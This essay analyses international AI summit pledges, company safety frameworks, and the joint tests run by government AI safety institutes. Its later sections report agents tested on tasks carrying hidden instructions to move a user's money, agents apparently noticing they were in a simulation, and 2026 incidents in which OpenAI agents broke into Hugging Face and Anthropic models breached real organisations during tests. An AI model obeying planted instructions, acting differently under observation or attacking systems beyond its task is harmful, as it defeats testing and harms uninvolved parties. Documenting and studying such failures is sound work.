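The fourth duty is by far the most demanding. The text also gives companies leeway by using "as appropriate" four times and by letting them change their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

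### Who published a framework

The deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. The Midas Project (2025), a technology industry watchdog, graded the first 16 signatories in a tracker. Ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), gives the breakdown: six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

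Those grades reflect both whether a company has a framework and how good it is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and helped to invent these frameworks, simply counts the companies that have one. The December edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12. By then the number of signatories had grown to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

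Of the 20 signatories, 12 have published a framework, but the Seoul summit can't be credited with all 12 because three companies had already published theirs. Anthropic did so in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. The table sorts all the signatories, using METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* to identify those without a framework.

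| | First 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Framework after Seoul | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| No framework by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

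Of the 17 signatories that had no safety framework before the Seoul summit, nine published their first one afterward. Among the first 16 signatories, seven of the 13 without a framework did so. The pledge can have caused roughly nine first frameworks at most. Google might be a tenth, because it published before the summit but probably knew what the host governments were about to ask for. Some of the nine would surely have published anyway, because governments were already drafting laws on the subject and companies that sell to large businesses have their own reasons to publish a safety policy.

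The timing is the best evidence that the summit mattered. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, a month after Paris, and still twelve in December. If companies had been publishing at their own pace, a few more should have appeared in those nine months. Instead, companies published before the deadline, and those that missed it still had not published by December. No later summit seems to have set them a new deadline.

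### What the frameworks contain

A company can meet a deadline with a document that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the twelve frameworks contain. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance within the company. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, giving more credit for firm wording such as "we will" than for tentative wording such as "we may consider". One of them made a first assessment in each area, and two others then reviewed all 780 scores.

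Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately high, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. A fairer comparison is with a framework that combines the companies' best existing provision on every criterion, which would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul average 29%, while the nine that published afterwards average 16%. The frameworks that the summit could have prompted are therefore much weaker. This is partly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have more safety staff than a company like Naver and have had time to revise their documents. The gap also fits the idea that a deadline does more to get companies to publish a framework than to make them write a good one.

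The frameworks are most specific about how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model, and nine of the twelve score at least 50% on this. The weakest measures for treating risks are those against loss of control, with a median score of 6%, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do. No company defines the risk it will accept clearly enough to score 25%, so regulators and the public would struggle to show that a company had exceeded its limit.

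On the fourth duty, METR's comparison shows that in December 2025 nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even these conditions often depend on the company's judgement. Meta's framework, for example, promised some of its security protections only as far as they were "commercially practicable".

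Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, so their scores may not reflect what companies do. A careful developer with a short framework would score lower than a careless one with a well-drafted framework. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that also helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check G42's.

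### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the best-known accusation that a company had broken the Seoul commitments. Google made the model available in March 2025 but published no safety information about it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating them. Google told TIME magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK institute.

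The dispute is mainly about timing. The seventh duty requires companies to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but it sets no deadline for each new model. Google had also called the March version "experimental", which leaves it unclear whether that version counted as deployed. Google has a reasonable defence on the text alone. But people need safety information when a model comes out to decide whether to trust it, so the parliamentarians were right that the delay defeated much of the purpose of publishing it.

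xAI's conduct that summer is harder to defend, although it drew less attention in Britain. As Stelling and colleagues report, the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and limits. Its own draft framework had promised to share such results. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results in cyber tests exceeded them. In August xAI published its final framework, without the thresholds.

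### The White House pledges as a comparison

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The Seoul text repeats all eight commitments in a single paragraph on "current best practices", so most of the American signatories were making them for the second time.

Wang and colleagues measured how well companies had kept the American pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed in 75.6% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which had joined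 a year after the first group, scored 13.3%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none got full marks. The average was about 17%, though the paper also gives a figure of 22.9%. Some of the companies that scored zero may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Others may have neglected the promise because outsiders can't check it, so they lose little by breaking it. All 16 companies had reported what their models can do, but a company with a product to sell would do this without a pledge.

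The 53% and 18% figures can't be used to judge whether companies kept the White House pledges better than the Seoul ones, because the two studies used different standards. But the studies do show that compliance was easier to check after Seoul. The White House had created no way to monitor the pledges, and researchers had to go through hundreds of documents to find out what companies had done. In Seoul, the two governments asked for a single document by a set date, and a small watchdog was able to publish its verdict nine days after the deadline. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of design, with precise wording and a public progress report within months.

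Like most of the evidence on summits, their study also doesn't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. They scored companies' actions, and many companies would have done much of the same without promising anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better. If so, the White House had mainly recruited companies that found the promises easy to keep.

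### How pledges harden into law

The European Union and California have turned voluntary promises about safety frameworks into legal duties, which makes the promises harder to break. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage severe risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

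Some of the wording in the European code and the Californian law closely follows what companies promised in Seoul. The companies agreed there to set thresholds and said that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The code requires risk tiers that "are measurable", including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. The law covers how developers define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

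However, California largely lets each company write the rules it must follow. A developer can be penalized for breaking a promise to run a specific test by a specific date, but saying it "may consider" testing commits it to almost nothing. The law could therefore encourage vaguer frameworks unless regulators also require detail. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A million-dollar penalty is also small for a company that spends billions on computing.

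### How pledges soften

Companies had begun to weaken their frameworks before the Californian law took effect. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by whether AI doubled the pace of progress in AI research, and later replaced this example with a looser comparison to "historical rates". It also began to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If every developer does that, each could use another's lower standards to justify lowering its own.

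Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the frameworks, removed its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, reaching version 3.4.

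Whether Anthropic's decision broke the Seoul commitments depends on which part of them one applies. The fourth duty commits a company not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds, with no exception for a close race. But the signatories also allowed their approaches to "evolve" if they gave their reasons in public, and Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained its decision at length. A company can therefore drop the strongest promise in the commitments and still claim to be following them. xAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, made their changes without clear justification.

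In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest developers had weakened key commitments. Its source was the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. xAI and Mistral AI, which had both signed in Seoul, failed. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, so it was unlikely to grade generously, but the changes to the companies' frameworks are public.

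### New Delhi and the White House accord

Later pledges covered different subjects. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian government announced voluntary commitments by international and Indian developers in two areas, neither of which concerns severe risk. The companies would share anonymised, aggregate data on how people use AI, to help governments study its effects on jobs and skills. They would also improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Both commitments suit India's priorities as host.

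These promises also required little of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of how people use their models, so another from either company would be weak evidence that the New Delhi summit had an effect. If a developer that had never released usage data did so before the Geneva summit, that would be stronger evidence.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", under which each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

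The accord's contents are better than its legal status suggests. All six companies had joined the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, though Nvidia signed later than the original signatories. Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve frameworks they assessed mostly lacked independent oversight, among other things. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver clearly provided for a board committee to oversee AI risks. Outsiders can also check whether a company has appointed an auditor. They will then need to know whether the auditor may examine the company's safety decisions or only its paperwork, and whether it can publish what it finds. None of the twelve frameworks promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

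### Whether pledges prepare law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary pledges see them as preparation for law. Companies try out different methods, legislators learn which ones work, and it becomes harder to argue that a duty is impossible once several competitors have accepted it. The frameworks fit this account well. Three companies had one before Seoul and twelve after Paris, so lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento could write rules around a type of document that most leading developers already had.

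But the pledges did not prompt the decision to legislate, because politicians in the EU and California wanted a law before the companies had promised anything in Seoul. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. That February, Californian legislators had introduced an earlier bill to make safety protocols mandatory, which the governor later vetoed. The pledges may still have influenced the content of the European code and Senate Bill 53.

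Critics think that pledges let companies and governments appear to act. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. The British department's answer to Computer Weekly is a small example of a government giving that impression, and more than two years later Britain still had no law requiring frontier developers to publish a framework. In Washington, the 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, but three years later the White House reached another voluntary agreement with companies.

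This is weaker evidence than it looks that the pledges delayed legislation, because neither government was clearly about to legislate. Britain already preferred light regulation before the pledges, and the Trump administration objects to most AI regulation on principle. Without the pledges, both countries might have had neither a law nor frameworks.

On balance, the pledges seem to have helped legislators who already wanted to act and done little to persuade those who didn't. They may also have made it easier for reluctant legislators to do nothing, since a minister can point to a signed pledge when asked about a law. A host government could make that harder by announcing, along with the pledge, the date on which it will introduce a bill if too few companies have complied, though no summit host seems to have tried this.

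## How technical meetings shape institutes and research

A company's promise to stop at a risk threshold is only as good as the test of whether a model has reached it. Leaders at a summit can't figure out how to run that test, so government scientists work on it at smaller meetings, often timed to coincide with a research conference.

Summits produce declarations, while technical meetings produce test protocols, research priorities and sometimes grants. Few people outside the field hear about these meetings. Officials can disagree at them without much political risk, because disputes over details such as the wording of a prompt won't embarrass national leaders. The two kinds of forum overlap. A cabinet secretary spoke at the International Network's first meeting, and its members have repeatedly used summits as deadlines.

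### Institutes before and after Seoul

The British institute grew out of a team that existed before the summit was planned. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, two months before Sunak announced the Bletchley meeting. Ministers renamed the team in September and used the summit in November to launch it as the AI Safety Institute, but the government had already promised about £100 million. By May 2024 the team had more than 30 researchers, according to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024).

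The United States announced its institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The summit is more likely to have made a difference here, although an executive order President Biden had signed two days earlier already gave the national standards agency work on AI testing. The American institute started much smaller, with $10 million and around a dozen staff. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and his co-authors think that the process leading to Bletchley heavily influenced all three institutes.

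In Seoul that May, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent on AI safety science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the statement set no specific goals. Under the statement, cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing resources and developing tests together. Germany and Italy signed but did not become members of the network, while Kenya joined later without having signed.

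| Member | Body | Before or after the Seoul summit |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute | Before (November 2023) |
| United States | AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Before (November 2023) |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Before (February 2024) |
| European Union | AI Office, which is also a regulator | Before (early 2024) |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre | Same month (designated in May 2024) |
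| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | After, with money announced in April 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | After, with plans announced at the summit |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | After (early 2025) |
| Kenya | AI Safety Institute | After (taking part in joint tests by 2025) |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | After (announced in November 2025) |

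All ten members now have an institute or something close to one, and half of them set theirs up after the Seoul summit. The effect of joining is probably smaller than this timing suggests, because Canada had announced its funding the month before Seoul, and South Korea and France each had a summit of their own to host. Kenya and Australia are the most likely cases of a government joining first and then creating a body to represent it at the meetings. Australian officials cited the summit declarations when they briefed their minister.

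### San Francisco, November 2024

The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Technical staff from its ten members attended, along with AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from some governments outside the Network. China did not attend. TIME reported that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer warned in a recorded message against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road".

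The organisers had chosen three subjects: AI-generated content such as deepfakes, the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. The members' joint mission statement was much broader. They described the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world", and agreed to work together on research, good practice in testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and including more countries. They also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including reproducibility and transparency, which few people would oppose.

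The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content and named the funders.

| Source | Amount in US dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the American foreign aid agency | 3.8 million | One fiscal year |
| Knight Foundation | 3 million | Not stated |
| South Korea | 1.8 million | Each year for four years |
| CSIRO, Australia's science agency | 1.42 million | Each year |
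| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | 1 million | Not stated |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 million | 2025 |

These amounts add up to $11.27 million, so the headline figure includes only one year of the Korean and Australian money. With all four Korean years, the total would be $16.67 million. But USAID's $3.8 million was for safe AI in its partner countries generally, and research on AI-generated content was only one possible use. USAID was also the least durable of the six, because the next administration dismantled it within months. South Korea's four-year pledge came closest to funding paid in instalments.

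Work on the topic continued, and in July 2025 Australia and Canada led the publication of a fuller research agenda on AI-generated content (Australian Department of Industry, 2025).

### Two months before a change of government

Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the meeting and had promised to repeal Biden's order on AI. The American institute was vulnerable because no statute protected it, though companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked Congress in October to pass one.

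Raimondo argued in her speech that the work belonged to neither party. "This room is bigger than politics," she said, according to Euronews' *AI experts and officials gather to discuss safety amid Trump administration uncertainty* (2024). She stressed that the institute was not a regulator, and that safety builds trust, which speeds adoption and so leads to more innovation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further than his hosts, telling the meeting that testing advanced models should be mandatory. In Sydney in 2026, Charlton made much the same case as Raimondo.

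Heather West of the think tank CEPA saw "no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180" on the institute's work. She was roughly right about the tests but wrong about how officials would justify them. The institute was renamed CAISI and hosted the Network in San Diego in December 2025. But NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the agency's part in the Network was meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, seven months before the institute took that name.

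Technical work has an advantage over a declaration because governments with different priorities can use it. A government needs to know whether a test score is meaningful if it wants to catch dangerous models, and also if it wants to prove that American models are the best.

### One model, three scores

In the first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public sets of questions. They met weekly and wrote down every choice they made. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

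| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The teams' mathematics scores differed because their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its working. After the three teams shared and debugged their code, the scores nearly matched.

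The reading comprehension test used the F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it gives. The scores differed because the Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams used basic ones. Both approaches are legitimate, because the first estimates what the model can do with help and the second what an ordinary user might get. But if a law had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore.

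The institutes wanted to study the testing procedure, so they had picked tests that were probably already too easy. The results didn't show whether Llama was dangerous, and the institutes didn't claim they did. The American team also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, so the Network made performance across languages its next subject.

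### Ten languages, then agents

The second exercise was presented at the Paris summit on 11 and 12 February 2025, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Members translated over 6,000 prompts for it, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore then used the prompts to test two models in ten languages.

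*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but generally within about 10 to 15% of it. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. These results come from a single run with few human reviewers per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

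The third exercise, published in July 2025 when the Network met in Vancouver, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes two strands. In the first, led by Singapore, two models received tasks in nine languages that involved fraud or the leaking of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but led the agent to a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger.

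The better model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. These scores overstate how unsafe the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work out how to do one. In the English tests, agents couldn't carry out around 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent that struggles with harmless tasks can therefore get the same score as one that carries out harmful ones, and Seah and colleagues suggest reporting each kind of task separately.

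The testers also checked whether other AI models could do the marking, which would make testing much cheaper. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Both classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Some of the agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to infer from the tests how they would behave in real use.

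The second strand, led by Britain, tested two models on hacking exercises while varying one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, lowered one model's performance and made no difference to the other's. Removing individual tools had no significant effect on either. The United States did not take part in the testing, though its partners used the American institute's version of one of the two sets of hacking tasks.

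### Who decides what to test

At a technical meeting, whoever builds the test has the kind of power a host has elsewhere. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published records of what each institute did in all three exercises. It finds that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

Kenya's role grew from marking Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks and their tools in the third. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them by its own method. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to spot their errors had little control over the scoring.

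There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, so a lack of money may not explain Kenya's smaller part. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a bigger one, and dividing up the work is sensible when one team already has the software running. Kenyan officials still got fraud onto the agenda by writing the tasks themselves, which gave them more influence over it than most governments get by signing a declaration.

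### Guidance in place of joint tests

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after the third. By the end of 2025 the Network had turned to written guidance. After the San Diego meeting, members published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose before they start and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised full guidance for the Network's July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The Network met in Seoul in July, again alongside a machine learning conference, and the guidance came out on time.

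The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they didn't build. It covers how to choose existing tests, set them up and find errors. It also tells evaluators to check automated marking against human judgement on a sample.

The guidance covers only automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. Those are most of the tests that someone worried about severe risk would want. An evaluator trying to prevent a breach like the one at Medicare would need other guidance, although the Network says it will cover agents next.

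The Network drew heavily on a draft by NIST, the American standards agency. NIST had already said in February that the members' early consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. The United States therefore supplied much of the text even though it had given up leading the Network and sat out a joint test. Supplying a draft is an easy and effective way to set an agenda, because most people who join a drafting exercise would rather edit a document than start one.

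### A report that governments don't have to approve

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and full editions came out before the summits in Paris and New Delhi. Because the field changes too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, the team also publishes shorter updates between editions.

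Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel, with one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, gave technical feedback only. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the report recommends no policies.

A government's nominee can object to a chapter on loss of control in Bengio's report but can't remove it. This avoids the main weakness of a declaration, where the least willing government limits what everyone else can say. However, no government has to agree with anything in the report. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow and lets each of them soften the wording, but makes the result harder to disown afterwards.

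Governments may do little with the International AI Safety Report, as the New Delhi summit showed. The report's second edition came out on 3 February 2026 to inform the summit, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Less than three weeks later, 87 countries, many of which had nominated people to the report's panel, endorsed a declaration that doesn't contain the word "risk".

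Officials do at least read the report. Australia's Department of Industry publishes it on its website, and the department's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) lists Australian contributors, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors, both familiar from the Sydney forums. This suggests that the report may matter in a smaller country partly because it gives local specialists a reason to be in touch with officials and a common text to cite. Neither the publication nor the list of contributors shows that the report changed any government decision.

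The report now also competes with the work of the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which released its first assessment in July 2026. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, complained that such efforts had mostly moved "in isolation" and wanted the UN to connect them. She runs the Partnership on AI and was about to co-lead a session at the UN's meeting in Geneva, so she had a stake in the UN taking that role.

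### The Singapore Consensus

Finlay also lists the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. It came from a government-backed meeting in April 2025 that brought more than 100 people from 11 countries to Singapore, alongside a large machine learning conference. Researchers from both American and Chinese institutions took part, which isn't possible in the International Network because China isn't a member.

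A planning committee of experts wrote a first draft, using the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the committee revised the text to keep what most of them could accept. It sorts research into three areas:

- **Assessment** means finding out how dangerous a system is, through tests, forecasts and audits.
- **Development** means building systems that are trustworthy from the start, including specifying what people want and training a model to do it.
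- **Control** means monitoring systems once they are in use and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Each area is meant to catch some of what the others miss. But together they cover nearly everything that AI safety researchers do, so the list gives funders little help in deciding what to drop. The Consensus is more useful as evidence that Chinese and American scientists could agree on a description of the field in the same spring that their governments were raising tariffs on each other.

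### Whether researchers follow

A researcher who reads a list of priorities may switch to a topic on it because the argument convinces her, because she expects grants to follow, or because she has already received a grant. The number of papers on that topic would rise in all three cases, and also if she had already planned to write them.

Britain has funded its priorities twice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it announced £8.5 million for Systemic AI Safety Grants, which pay for work on how AI affects the institutions and infrastructure around it. The first round, that October, offered £4 million, with up to £200,000 per project. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025 with £15 million. By the end of the New Delhi summit, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined the project's funders, its total had reached £27 million, and its first round of grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries.

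The 60 funded projects show that many people will work on alignment if they are paid to, but not how many of them are new to it. Academics are good at describing their existing work in a funder's terms, and some of the 60 projects would have gone ahead more slowly with other funding. The British institute could find out by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If most of them are still working on alignment two years later, the grants mainly sped up existing work. If most have gone back to other subjects, the grants changed what people study.

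Officials who announce priorities without funding them seem to attract members more easily than they produce results. The American institute set up a consortium in 2024 to help with measurement, and membership rose from about 200 organisations to about 280. Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that the agency had published no record of the group's meetings, goals or achievements. The members may have done useful work in private, but joining required little of them.

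Adan and colleagues give the best evidence that resources matter separately from ideas. Besides the joint tests, they studied twelve African projects on AI evaluation from 2022 to 2025. African researchers led the design of eight, so they did not lack priorities, but all twelve projects relied on temporary resources such as research grants, free credits from cloud companies or a slot in someone else's exercise. Where researchers designed the study but didn't control the computing it needed, they never had more than partial independence. Part of that result follows from how Adan and colleagues define independence, and twelve cases are few. But a Ugandan group with a foundation grant did high-quality work, and one of its studies used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, so fairly small sums can make a large difference to researchers who have no funding.

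Institutes also influence researchers by giving away tools. Britain released its testing software, Inspect, just before the Seoul summit, and Singapore offers a similar package called Moonshot. The Network used both in its first joint test and now refers outside evaluators to them in its guidance. Inspect comes with ready-made tests, which researchers will probably run before writing their own. The institute's choice of tests can therefore affect what researchers measure, even if they haven't read a declaration or won a grant.

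## How outside events change a forum's agenda

Governments take years to develop tests and research programmes, but within days an accident can change what voters and parliaments want a summit to discuss. By the time this happens, the host has usually chosen a theme, booked a venue and told sponsors what they are paying for. The host can rewrite the programme, defend it, or keep the title and change what people discuss, which is easier if the title is vague.

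Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the 1990s. His definition requires that officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Officials then have to answer questions before they have prepared a response. Birkland also found that an event's effect depends partly on whether organised groups take it up.

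A host can add a session to a summit a few months ahead and change the declaration even later. EU governments, for example, were discussing drafts of the Paris declaration four weeks before that summit. A host can't as easily replace ministers with presidents or move a conference that depends on a nearby event.

### What Switzerland wanted from a summit

The fifth summit in the series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, announced in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that it wanted to host the summit. Its reasons appear in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of cabinet papers from the ministry responsible for communications (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA) that became public under the country's transparency law.

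The ministries wanted to present Switzerland as a strong place for AI research and business, and as a mediator between the great powers. They also wanted small Swiss companies to use more AI. Finally, they wanted to protect Geneva's position. According to the papers, UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York, and countries in the Gulf and Europe were courting international organisations.

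Their first paper, from June 2025, warned that AI could discriminate, make decisions nobody can explain and misuse sensitive data. It mentioned the safety risks of rapidly advancing AI only to explain why Sunak had held the Bletchley summit. Officials had no particular reason to emphasise those risks, since the Paris summit had just moved away from them.

The ministries proposed a meeting of ministers because bringing in heads of government would cost several million Swiss francs more. They estimated the total at about 5 million francs, compared with about 43 million francs for Bletchley and €13 million, excluding security, for Paris. Part of the saving came from holding the summit alongside AI for Good, an annual conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The government ruled out extra federal money, leaving a gap of 2 million francs. By the time of a follow-up paper, cantons,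 companies, foundations, universities and others had promised 2.5 million francs, some of it only verbally.

These savings were sensible, but they made the plan harder to change. The date depended on another conference, the guest list depended on the security budget, and the sponsors had made their promises when the summit was mainly about innovation.

### The July incidents and the August plan

Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, announced the summit's dates in early July 2026. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that its two priorities would be AI as a driver of prosperity and AI's "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Cash's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* reports Rösti saying that he would regret it if AI's risks were the main subject by the end of the summit.

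Days later, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had nothing to do with the test. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of about 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests.

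The Hugging Face attack fits Birkland's definition well because the public heard about it before anyone had established the cause. The Medicare breach in Australia became public only in September, when journalists had already learned from the earlier incidents what to ask.

The Swiss government confirmed its plan on 12 August, after the July disclosures. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the expected cost as nearly 6 million francs. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who had led the physics laboratory CERN for ten years, to carry out the plan. It also ruled that sponsors' contributions must not influence the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* confirms that the government decided against a leaders' meeting because of the cost.

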